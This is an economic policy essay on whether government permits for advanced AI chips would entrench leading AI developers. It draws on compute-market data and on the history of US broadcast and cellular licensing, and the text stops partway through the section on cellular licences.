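# Do permits for advanced AI chips entrench the leading developers?

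## What a chip permit is and how it could protect leading firms

A chip permit is official permission to buy, hold or use the specialised processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments already require similar permission for certain sales, such as the export licence the United States requires for shipments of the most powerful processors to China. Some researchers and policymakers want to go further and require permits for large-scale AI computing itself, mostly for safety. A regulator who knows which companies have the chips can set conditions on their use and cut off a company that breaks them.

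The main economic objection to chip permits is that they might protect the leading companies from competition. Economists call this entrenchment, meaning that the leaders keep their position because of the permit rules, when rivals would otherwise have entered or caught up. A company that would have stayed ahead anyway, because it has more money or better engineers, is not entrenched by permits. Whether a protected company would spend more or less on safety is a separate question.

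### Why chips can be licensed

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, measured in operations or number of chips. An advanced AI chip is a processor built to train or run large models, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply.

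Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the early case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and they argued that only compute is easy to control. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost and no authority can recall it. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can refuse to let others use them, and nobody else can use a chip while one company is using it. Chips can also be counted, and their speed and memory can be measured. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power.

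Advanced AI chips also come from only a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data-centre graphics processors. A regulator could therefore watch a handful of sellers instead of thousands of buyers. Chip design has since become less concentrated. By the end of 2025, Google's own processors were equivalent to almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power inside China. Controlling Nvidia's sales therefore no longer gives the United States control over the world's supply.

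Sastry and colleagues recognized the danger of entrenchment in general terms. They listed the concentration of power as a risk and advised governments not to regulate small-scale computing.

### The field in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates the compute of five American frontier developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power as a mixed fleet of chips.

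| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

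The table leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories, which compete on capability with fewer chips. A developer's rank in compute also does not determine its rank in quality. Anthropic was third in compute at the end of 2025, but its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's combined capability index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm leaves and its customers spread among the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent and the index rises to about 3,580. If they all go to the largest firm, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 percent and the index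 rises to 3,800. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The five developers in the table score about 2,220 on the index if they are treated as the whole market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that some 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five used a little under 40 percent of the total. If the market is all AI computing, they contribute only about 325 points. The higher figure is the better guide here because permits aimed at frontier training would affect the firms that do it, but the intervals in the table are wide, so the last two digits are not reliable.

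Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent nearly all of it from such firms.

Many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the leaders. On 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on one widely used index and open models held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model,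 and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months since January 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure is probably closer to the true gap in general ability. Even so, a rival less than a year behind is close by the standards of most industries. If permits entrenched the leaders, that lag should lengthen or the number of open-weight developers should fall.

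Total supply is growing fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI considers the signs statistically insignificant and says they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

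The largest developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this continued, two leaders that start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. The calculation is deliberately naive, and Epoch AI doubts that investment could keep up. But it shows that the field may narrow even without permits, so a rise in the HHI after a permit law would be little evidence by itself that the law caused it.

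### Five choices in the design of a permit

Permit schemes differ in what they license, whether the number of permits is fixed, how officials assign them, whether holders can trade them, and how renewal works.

A government can license the sale of a chip, its possession, the building that houses it, or the training run it performs, and that choice determines who holds the permit. If chip owners need one, the holders are mostly cloud companies, and a developer that rents chips depends on its provider's permit. Some of these providers also compete with the developers they supply. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power at SpaceX's data centres in Memphis. If chip users need a permit, the burden falls directly on developers. The unit used to measure computing power also matters. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in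 one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a permit measured in raw operations would be worth much more to a firm with the newest chips.

Permits can go to everyone who qualifies, like driving licences, or be limited in number, like taxi licences in a city that issues only a few thousand. A ceiling on compute would resemble the taxi licence, but its effect would change as demand grew. If regulators capped new capacity at twice the current rate and growth continued as before, the cap would start to restrict it in nine months.

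When there are fewer permits than applicants, officials can judge the applicants' merits, as American regulators did for broadcasters until 1993. They can also hold a lottery, or sell to the highest bidder, as they have done with American radio frequencies since 1994. Finally, they can give permits free to existing users in proportion to past use, which economists call grandfathering. This method most obviously favors incumbents, but which ones it favors can depend heavily on the base year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so permits in proportion to 2023 spending would have kept it a minor firm.

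If permits can be traded, a newcomer who missed the original allocation can buy in, but a leader can also buy the newcomer out, so most schemes that allow trade need some limit on how much one firm may hold. Short permit terms give newcomers more chances to enter, but few investors will fund a building if its permit might lapse in two years. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle at $35 billion. Long terms with near-automatic renewal solve the investment problem but turn the permit into something close to property.

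### Compliance cost and scarcity rent

Permits can entrench leading firms through compliance costs, even if every qualified applicant gets one. Much of what an application requires, such as lawyers, security audits and safety tests, costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose it comes to $20 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of compute spending for a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, roughly Anthropic's current rate, and 20 percent for one that spends $100 million. Exempting small firms helps the smallest, but it shifts the burden to firms about to cross the threshold, which are often the challengers one would want to protect. Delay can have a similar effect. A six-month wait for a decision is longer than the gap between the best open and closed models on Raschka's measure.

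Scarcity rent is the extra profit a permit holder earns because others cannot get a permit. It arises only when permits are capped below the number of chips that chipmakers would otherwise have sold. If an hour of work on one H100 costs $2 to supply and the cap pushes the market price to $3, the extra dollar is the rent. For a million H100-equivalents running all year, the rent comes to almost $9 billion. Permit holders keep that money if the government gives the permits away, but most of it goes to the treasury if the government sells them in a competitive auction.

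It is not obvious how far the rent entrenches anyone. Where permits can be sold, a firm that got its permits free gives up the sale price each time it uses one, so in principle it faces the same cost as a newcomer who has to buy. In practice, the newcomer must first raise the cash, while the incumbent can borrow against its permits. A permit may also be worth more to the leader than to anyone else because holding it keeps a rival out, in which case the leader will outbid a newcomer who would have made better use of it.

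A chip shortage raises prices even without permits. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour of chip time had risen about 30 percent that year, and attributed the rise mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity. A permit ceiling would worsen such a shortage unless it were set high enough to have no effect.

Compliance cost and scarcity rent also have different remedies. Simpler forms, quicker decisions and sensible thresholds reduce compliance cost but don't affect scarcity rent, which depends on how many permits are issued and who gets them.

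### Why radio is the usual comparison

Governments have rationed radio frequencies since the 1920s and have tried nearly every method, including hearings, lotteries and auctions. The winners, the prices and what happened to the losers are all on record, and no such record exists for AI. But chips differ from frequencies in ways that affect how much of the record applies to them.

Hoarding chips would be much harder than hoarding radio spectrum, because factories make more chips every year and nobody can make more spectrum, though better equipment fits more traffic into it. Somebody has to decide who broadcasts, since two stations on the same frequency in the same town ruin each other's signal. Data centres don't interfere with each other, so a limit on compute would be a political decision, which officials could loosen. With the world's stock growing 2.6 times a year, a firm that holds a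 quarter of it and buys nothing more has less than a tenth a year later. Only a ceiling that stopped the growth would preserve its share.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. A firm without a permit can therefore reach last year's frontier with far fewer chips, whereas a broadcaster without a frequency cannot broadcast at all. But the leaders use the better algorithms too, on more hardware, which limits how much challengers gain. In Epoch's figures, open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months in October 2025 and four in the first months of 2026.

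A company can also rent chips across a border. A broadcast licence covers the area around a transmitter, but a developer in one country can train a model in a data centre in another, and Sastry and colleagues noted that most AI development already ran on rented machines. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute excludes what they rent abroad. A licence on chip sales does not cover these rentals unless the law also binds cloud companies. A newcomer refused a permit at home may be able to rent abroad instead, but its options are limited at present. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so an American permit on use would cover most of the machines available to rent.

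## Broadcast licences awarded by comparative hearing, 1927 to 1993

For most of the twentieth century, anyone who wanted to run a radio or television station in the United States needed a licence, which a federal commission issued for free. When several applicants wanted the same frequency, the commission held a comparative hearing, in which it compared them on stated criteria and chose the one it judged best. The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) ran the system from 1927 until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over in 1934. The statute required both to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" and left them to work out what that meant.

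Before 1927 the Commerce Department had protected whichever station used a frequency first. In July 1926 Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, announced that the department would stop enforcing these rights, and for seven months stations could broadcast on any frequency they liked. Courts began to protect existing stations instead. The *Chicago Tribune* won an injunction in Illinois against a station that was interfering with its own station, WGN. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) argues that commercial broadcasters preferred a licensing law to court-enforced first-come rights, which would have let newcomers settle on empty frequencies. They accepted some supervision by Congress and got a barrier to entry in return. If Hazlett is right, the people who designed American broadcast licensing meant it to entrench the leading stations.

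### The reallocation of 1928

In March 1928 Congress required the FRC to spread broadcasting equally over five geographic zones. The FRC responded with General Order 40, which took effect that November and moved most of the country's stations to new frequencies. The order set aside 40 of the 90 channels available to American stations for high-powered stations, each with a channel to itself at night. The several hundred other stations shared the remaining channels, with limits on their power and often on their hours.

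The commissioners preferred stations with good equipment, sound finances and programmes for a general audience, so they tended to rank commercial stations above those that colleges, churches or unions ran for their own purposes. Colleges often received low power and daytime hours. Licences lasted only a few months, so a commercial station sharing a college's channel could keep asking for more of the airtime, and each request might force the college to send a lawyer and an engineer to Washington. The number of college stations fell from about 95 in 1927 to fewer than half that by 1930. Dozens had already closed before 1927 for lack of money, so the order does not explain the whole decline. But repeated hearings and new technical standards imposed fixed costs that fell hardest on the stations with the least revenue.

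Established commercial stations could lose their frequencies. The zone quotas let applicants in states with fewer stations than their quota ask for frequencies that stations in other states were already using. In a case that ended in a 1933 Supreme Court opinion (reprinted in the trade bulletin NAB Reports), the FRC took a frequency from two Chicago stations and gave it to one in Gary, Indiana. The largest stations were safer, and 25 of them kept exclusive use of their channels at night until 1980, when the FCC decided to admit another 125 stations to those channels.

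### How a contested application worked

An applicant for an AM radio station first had to find a frequency that would not interfere with existing stations and pay for the engineering work to show it. FM and television applicants had it easier because the FCC had already assigned channels to particular cities. The FCC then listed the application for 30 days, during which anyone could apply for the same frequency. KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), which the accounting firm wrote for the FCC, notes that filing first earned no preference. A rival could therefore let someone else pay to find a frequency, then apply for it.

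The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945) required the FCC to hear mutually exclusive licence applications together. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company had applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilohertz. Two months later Ashbacker Radio asked to move its Muskegon station to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two would interfere intolerably, granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker's. The Court held that the grant made Ashbacker's hearing worthless because the frequency was already taken. Ashbacker would have had to displace a licensee instead of competing for an open channel, which the majority noted was hard for newcomers. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the FCC had weighed both applications and could reasonably want a station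 on the air as early as possible.

An examiner, later called an administrative law judge, heard witnesses at the joint hearing and wrote an initial decision. Parties often asked to add issues, usually by accusing a rival of misleading the FCC about its finances or plans. The loser could appeal to a review board, then to the commissioners, and finally to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The applicants could settle at any point, and according to KPMG, one of them often bought out the others with cash, payment of their costs or a merger. That made it profitable to apply without intending to broadcast, and in 1990 the FCC limited what applicants could collect in settlements.

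The process was slow. A contest for an FM station in the small town of Selbyville, Delaware, drew four applicants. A judge picked a winner in 1989, the review board ruled in 1990 and the Commission in 1991. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1992, and the Commission confirmed its choice twice more. In December 1993 the court reversed the Commission and ordered a new proceeding.

### The criteria and why the court rejected one of them

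Early hearings had no fixed list of criteria. In a Boston television contest that the FCC sent to hearing in 1954, six applicants competed on some 13 factors, including the owners' local residence, civic activities and variety of occupations (*Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*, D.C. Circuit, 1958). Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit later explained that the FCC had come under heavy pressure to develop specific criteria as broadcasting grew after the war and unassigned frequencies ran short. It did so in a policy statement of July 1965, which named two objectives: the best practicable service to the public and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media. The FCC applied the statement at once, even to a hearing it had ordered ten months earlier.

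| Criterion in the 1965 statement | What helped or hurt an applicant |
|---|---|
| Diversification of control | Owning other media hurt, especially large or nearby holdings |
| Full-time participation by owners | Owners who would manage the station themselves helped, more so if they lived locally |
| Proposed programmes | Counted only if the applicants' plans differed significantly |
| Past broadcast record | Counted only if unusually good or bad |
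| Efficient use of the frequency | Reaching more people helped |
| Character | Fraud, antitrust violations or lying to the FCC hurt |
| Other factors | Anything else an applicant could show to be relevant |

The FCC gave great weight to the second criterion, the integration of ownership and management. By the 1980s it scored this with a formula modelled on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Each owner who promised to work at the station earned 10,000 × (ownership share) × (weekly hours ÷ 40)². A sole owner who promised 40 hours a week scored 10,000, and one who promised 36 scored 8,100. A lead of 1,250 points outweighed advantages such as experience and local knowledge. A sole owner who promised 40 hours but knew nothing about broadcasting or the town would therefore beat a veteran broadcaster and lifelong resident who promised 36.

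Susan Bechtel, one of the Selbyville applicants, did not propose to manage her station, but her proposed signal would have reached 21 percent more people than the winner's. The judge and review board had no power to set aside the FCC's preference for owners who would manage their own stations, and the Commission refused to discuss her objections when it first heard her case. In *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit struck the preference down as arbitrary. The FCC did almost nothing to hold winners to their promises. Winners could sell the station after a year, and the buyer did not have to manage it personally. In 28 years the FCC had collected no evidence that owner-managers ran better stations, and when Bechtel challenged it to name one winner who had kept the promise for long, it could not.

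The formula did not even measure ownership well. It ignored partners who had no say in the business, so one applicant got full credit although its managing partner held only 10 percent of the equity and had paid $10 for it. Applicants arranged their affairs to raise their scores. In the Selbyville case, friends who owned a station together swore not to consult each other, and wealthy retirees promised to move to small towns with which they had no connection.

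The court also said more generally that once an agency announces what it rewards, applicants will adopt or fake it, and the criterion stops distinguishing good applicants from bad. An AI regulator that awarded a limited number of chip permits for promises about safety would face the same problem unless it kept checking whether permit holders fulfilled those promises and could revoke permits.

The FCC suspended its hearings in 1994. In 1997 Congress ordered auctions for commercial broadcast licences. The first auction, in 1999, included some of the applications that had been waiting since *Bechtel*.

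### Who won the licences

KPMG's *Utilization Rates, Win Rates, and Disparity Ratios for Broadcast Licenses* (2000) reports that from 1970 to 1993 the FCC awarded 2,437 licences by comparative hearing and 6,178 to applicants whom nobody challenged, so hearings decided 28 percent. The licences awarded by hearing probably made up a much larger share of the total value, since applicants competed for the best frequencies.

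On paper the criteria favoured newcomers. Owning a newspaper or another station counted against an applicant, and the Bechtel court observed that even an applicant with a clear lead on integration normally won only if it had no other media interests. But a large company that would have lost the hearing could buy the station from the winner a year later, and the law barred the FCC from considering whether another buyer would serve the public better. In such a sale the winner kept the scarcity rent. A holding cap did restrain large companies, limiting each owner to a fixed number of stations from the 1950s.

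Before 1965 the FCC's criteria were looser, which left more room for favouritism. Noam (1998), in *Spectrum Auctions*, writes that after the 1952 election newspapers that had endorsed Eisenhower had a chance of a television licence, and those that had backed his opponent did not. Noam gives no count, and most newspapers endorsed Eisenhower anyway, so the claim is hard to test. Individual cases do suggest favouritism, though. In Boston the licence went to a company that owned one of the city's main newspapers, despite the FCC's stated dislike of concentrated media ownership. In 1958 Commissioner Richard Mack resigned after a House investigation showed that he had taken money from a lawyer connected to the winner of a Miami television channel.

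Black applicants got little from the system for its first four decades. In a contest over an Orlando television channel, one applicant asked for credit for having two Black shareholders, and the FCC replied that the Communications Act was colour-blind. The D.C. Circuit overruled the FCC, and from the mid-1970s minority ownership counted in an applicant's favour. By then few valuable frequencies were left. According to KPMG's history, the hundred largest television markets had no vacant commercial channel in 1980 in the VHF band, which every set could receive. The Supreme Court noted in 1990 that minorities had owned less than 1 percent of the country's stations in 1978 and 2.1 percent in 1986.

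### The television freeze and the three networks

The FCC used hearings to decide who got a channel, but it decided separately how many channels there would be and where. Its most important decision of this kind followed a freeze on new television stations. The FCC had placed some early stations too close together, so it stopped processing applications from September 1948 to April 1952 while it worked out a new plan. During the freeze, the 108 stations that already had permits faced no new competition, and most cities with television had a single station, which usually preferred programmes from NBC or CBS, the two strongest networks.

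The new plan provided for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities and reserved 242 of the stations for educational broadcasters, who had done badly in 1928. It used the 12 existing VHF channels and added 70 in a higher band, UHF. The FCC's first priority was to get at least one signal to every part of the country, and its second was to give every community at least one station of its own. The VHF channels were better, and spreading them so widely left few for any one city. Only a handful of large cities got four or more commercial VHF stations. A network needs a station in each big market to sell national advertising, so there was room for about three networks.

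UHF stations were supposed to make up the difference. Most television sets could not receive them without a converter until Congress required manufacturers to include UHF tuners from 1964, and a UHF transmitter needed about ten times the power of a VHF transmitter to cover the same area. By 1960 only 75 UHF stations were on the air, about 15 percent of the commercial total, although 70 percent of the channel assignments were UHF.

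| Date | VHF stations | UHF stations | National commercial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1952 | 108 | 0 | 4 |
| End of 1956 | 395 | 96 | 3 |
| 1980 | 517 | 382 | 3 |

The 1956 and 1980 station counts come from KPMG's history; those for 1980 are the commercial channel assignments that were not vacant.

DuMont, the network that disappeared, belonged to a manufacturer of television sets and had competed with NBC, CBS and ABC since the 1940s. It had asked the FCC for a plan with at least four VHF channels in most large markets. Under the plan the FCC chose instead, DuMont had to rely in many cities on a UHF station or a few spare hours from another network's affiliate. The network shut down over 1955 and 1956.

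DuMont also had no radio network, while NBC and CBS could draw on profits, performers and loyal affiliates from theirs. ABC was nearly as weak, but in 1953 it merged with a cinema chain that had money to invest. The film company Paramount owned a large minority stake in DuMont, and the FCC counted Paramount's own two stations toward DuMont's limit of five, so DuMont could never own more than three. A rule meant to prevent concentration thus held back the smallest competitor. Even a better-financed DuMont would have faced the same shortage of cities with a fourth station. The channel plan probably left room for only three networks, and DuMont was probably the one to fail because of its lack of money and its link to Paramount.

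### FM radio

Broadcast regulation also had a reputation for holding back new technology. Noam lists the exclusion or delay of new technologies among the failings of the administrative system and gives the early history of FM as an example. The engineer Edwin Armstrong developed FM in the 1930s to broadcast with much less static than AM. The FCC authorised commercial FM stations from 1941 on frequencies between 42 and 50 megahertz. In 1945 it moved FM to its present band, which starts at 88 megahertz. The move forced about 50 stations to replace their transmitters and made some 400,000 receivers useless.

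The FCC said it moved FM to avoid interference. Its engineers expected that during peaks of solar activity the upper atmosphere would reflect distant FM signals and spoil reception in the old band. Armstrong thought the danger greatly exaggerated and blamed the move on the established industry, above all RCA, which owned NBC and wanted frequencies for television. The FCC's decision to give part of the old FM band to television looks suspicious, because television is more sensitive to interference than FM. But the lowest television channels did later suffer from distant signals, so the engineers' worry had some basis.

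The 1945 move to new frequencies explains only part of FM's slow start. Most early FM licences went to companies that already owned AM stations, and the FCC let them broadcast the same programmes on both, which gave listeners little reason to buy a new set. Manufacturers and advertisers were also putting their money and attention into television. The number of FM stations fell from roughly 700 around 1950 to about 530 in the middle of the decade. FM grew quickly on those same frequencies from the 1960s, after stereo arrived and the FCC limited duplicate programmes in larger cities. That suggests the larger obstacle was that incumbents held the new licences and had no reason to compete with their own AM stations.

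The FCC reserved the whole extension of the AM band, created by international agreement, for existing AM stations that agreed to move there, to relieve congestion. The NAACP and other groups asked the FCC to give some of the new channels to minority owners, but it refused.

### Coase and the case against hearings

The legal justification for choosing broadcasters was scarcity. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's powers on the ground that radio could not accommodate everyone who wanted to use it. Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, replied that almost all the things people use are scarce, including land and labour, and that prices normally determine who gets them, without government hearings.

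Coase attributed the confusion of 1926 to a lack of property rights. Farming would be chaotic too if one person could plant a field, a second could build a house on the crop and a third could knock the house down for a car park. The remedy would be title to the land, without a commission to choose the farmers. The law has to determine who owns a newly discovered cave, but whether it is used to store bank records or grow mushrooms depends on who will pay more. Likewise, the government could define the right to use a frequency, sell it to the highest bidder and let the buyer resell it. Coase thought hearings had survived because the possibility of using prices "has never been seriously faced". Communications experts mocked the proposal, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, and the first American spectrum auction did not take place until July 1994.

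Defenders of hearings answered that broadcasters shape public debate, so it matters who owns a station in a way that it does not matter who owns a cave. They also argued that an auction would favour the rich, and that a government that had sold a frequency would lose control over what the station did for its community. *Lifting Voices* (Sandoval, 2020), testimony to a House committee, still defends spreading ownership widely as essential to democratic debate and cites the 1965 statement as part of that tradition.

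The aim is reasonable, but hearings did little to achieve it. The economist Harvey Levin, whom Hazlett cites, found that FCC licensing seemed to raise the industry's profits more than it improved diversity or public service. A government that sells licences can also write obligations into them beforehand and give small bidders a discount. Hazlett argues that hearings lasted because they suited both broadcasters and politicians. Broadcasters got valuable licences free, and worry about their licences kept them from offending politicians. This explains better than Coase's account why Congress rejected repeated proposals to charge for licences over several decades.

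Coase's argument applies only partly to chip permits. It shows that a shortage alone does not require officials to choose among companies. But a safety permit is meant to limit harm to people who are not party to the sale, and the highest bidder is not necessarily the most careful.

### How much came from the hearings

Three networks of equal size score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and four score 2,500, so losing a fourth equal competitor would have raised concentration substantially. However, the FCC did not license networks, and a hearing could only choose which applicant got a city's third channel, not create a fourth. If the FCC had auctioned the same channels in 1952, the owners would have been different, but the number of networks would very probably have been the same. Vacancies in 1980 support this, because the hundred largest markets had no free commercial VHF channel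 but 86 unused UHF channels. Applicants could have obtained a UHF channel without winning a hearing against NBC, but those channels were not worth having.

Hearings worsened the difficulties of new television networks for a few crucial years. After the freeze, the FCC could grant uncontested channels quickly, but the contested ones were in the big cities that a new network needed most. Boston's third commercial VHF station went on the air in November 1957, after DuMont had closed. Pittsburgh, one of the largest markets, had only one commercial VHF station until that year. ABC faced the same delays and survived, so delay alone did not cause DuMont's closure, but it used up money that DuMont could not replace.

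The limit on channels was also a choice. Only 12 VHF channels existed, but the FCC could have put more of them in large cities, as DuMont asked, or moved all television to UHF, where there was more room. It preferred local stations in small towns, which reduced competition everywhere. Established stations benefited greatly, and Levin estimated that about 80 percent of VHF stations' profits were licence rents. For chip permits, the equivalent of the channel plan is the ceiling on total compute, which would probably affect the number of frontier developers more than the method of choosing among applicants.

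The fourth network came when the channel limit loosened. From about 1979, cable television carried UHF stations into homes with the same picture quality as VHF. Fox started in 1986, while the FCC was still holding comparative hearings, and relied heavily on UHF affiliates. It bought its core stations from another broadcaster, including two, in New York and Washington, that had once belonged to DuMont.

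## Cellular licences: two per city, then a lottery

In 1970 the FCC began to set aside frequencies for mobile radio from the underused UHF television band and from the federal government, and 50 megahertz eventually went to cellular telephones. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with its own low-power transmitter, so that callers in different parts of the city can use the same frequency at once. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the concept in 1947. According to *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman 1997), the technology was ready for commercial use in the early 1970s, but the first American network did not open until late 1983, in Chicago.

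The FCC spent much of that time deciding which companies to admit. AT&T, which ran most of the country's local telephone service, wanted a single network in each city, arguing that one operator would use the frequencies more efficiently than two. Paging companies and other would-be entrants wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out, because mobile telephones might one day compete with its local monopoly.

### One licence for the telephone company, one for everybody else

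In 1981 the FCC settled on two licences in each market. It had planned to issue one, but concluded that two carriers could share the available spectrum and would compete to some extent, according to *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The FCC divided the country into 306 metropolitan and 428 rural markets. Each licence carried 20 megahertz, and the FCC kept 10 in reserve. It set aside one licence in each market for the local telephone company and opened the other to everyone else. A firm could not control both licences in a market, but it could hold licences in any number of markets.

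The set-aside worked much like grandfathering, since the local telephone companies got a free licence because of a business they already had. It also saved time, because companies that served the same city usually merged their claims. In New York, three of them split the licence 54, 36 and 10 percent. The telephone companies' networks typically opened a year or two before their rivals'. Hausman argues that this head start did no lasting harm to competition, because the rivals could resell the telephone company's service under their own names until their networks were ready. By 1996 the rival had more subscribers than the telephone company in many cities. So the free licence did not entrench the telephone company against the other licence holder, but the rule protected both of them from everyone else, since no third network could open.

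### From hearings to a lottery

The FCC first planned to award the open licence by comparative hearing. It began accepting applications in mid-1982, thirty markets at a time, starting with the largest. Kwerel (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, counts 141 applications for the open licences in the first thirty markets, fewer than five per market. Even so, the hearings soon seemed likely to stall in legal argument, and the FCC encouraged applicants to form partnerships. MCI, Metromedia, the Washington Post and LIN Broadcasting won shares of licences that way.

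Congress had authorised lotteries in 1981, and in 1984 the FCC announced that it would use them for the remaining markets. Companies had already applied for the next sixty markets, expecting hearings, so each market had only a few applicants. These applicants knew how many rivals they had and preferred a certain share to a gamble, so they formed partnerships too. According to the GAO, the FCC never had to hold a lottery for those markets. Nobody had yet applied for the smaller markets.

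| Markets, by size | How the open licence found an owner | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | Hearings and partnerships | 141 |
| 31 to 90 | Partnerships | Relatively few |
| 91 to 306, and 428 rural | Lottery | Nearly 400,000 |

Almost any American citizen could now enter the lottery once in each market. Applicants had to show that they had the money and skill to build a telephone network, but firms known as application mills sold ready-made engineering plans and financial documents. The draws ran until 1989. If a winner turned out to be unqualified, the FCC had to start again. In 2002 it was still writing rules to fill four rural markets whose original winners had dropped out or failed to qualify.

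Congress had refused to let the FCC hold auctions instead. Hazlett attributes this refusal, like the earlier ones, to the interests of broadcasters. An auction, unlike a lottery, would have set a precedent that the value of a licence belonged to the Treasury, and broadcasters might have been charged next. Members of Congress also liked the idea of hundreds of small local telephone businesses. Hazlett's explanation fits what happened in 1993, when Congress allowed auctions but exempted broadcasting.

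### What the applicants spent

A lottery for free licences encourages rent-seeking, the economists' term for spending money to capture an existing profit instead of producing something. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million and an application costs $2,000. With 1,000 applicants, each has a chance worth $10,000, so more people will apply. The number stops growing at about 5,000, when the chance of winning is worth no more than the application costs. By then the applicants have together spent $10 million on paperwork for one licence worth $10 million.

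Hazlett and the economist Robert Michaels estimated in 1993 that applicants spent between $500 million and $1 billion on the cellular lotteries. That is $1,250 to $2,500 for each of the 400,000 applications. The FCC charged only $200 for a rural application in 1988, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless, so most of the money must have gone on preparing the documents.

The applicants wasted much less than the simple theory predicts. About 644 open licences were left for the lotteries, and each drew about 600 entries on average. Hazlett puts the value of all the rural licences in 1990 at about $10 billion, or roughly $12 million each. At that price a one-in-600 chance was worth about $20,000, ten times the cost of an entry. The limit of one entry per person in each market held down the number of applications, and few people foresaw how valuable the licences would become. In the early 1980s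 AT&T predicted about a million American cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996. Most of the scarcity rent therefore went to the lottery winners and later owners.

A lottery for chip permits would probably attract more waste than the cellular lottery did, because the value of advanced chips is already widely known. Regulators could reduce the waste by charging a high entry fee or requiring a deposit, but a fee close to the permit's expected value would amount to an auction with a random winner.

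### How the licences ended up with a few large carriers

Most lottery winners did not want to run a telephone network. Many quickly sold their licences to established carriers, some for millions of dollars. Members of Congress who had refused to allow auctions then demanded to know what the FCC had done to stop speculators.

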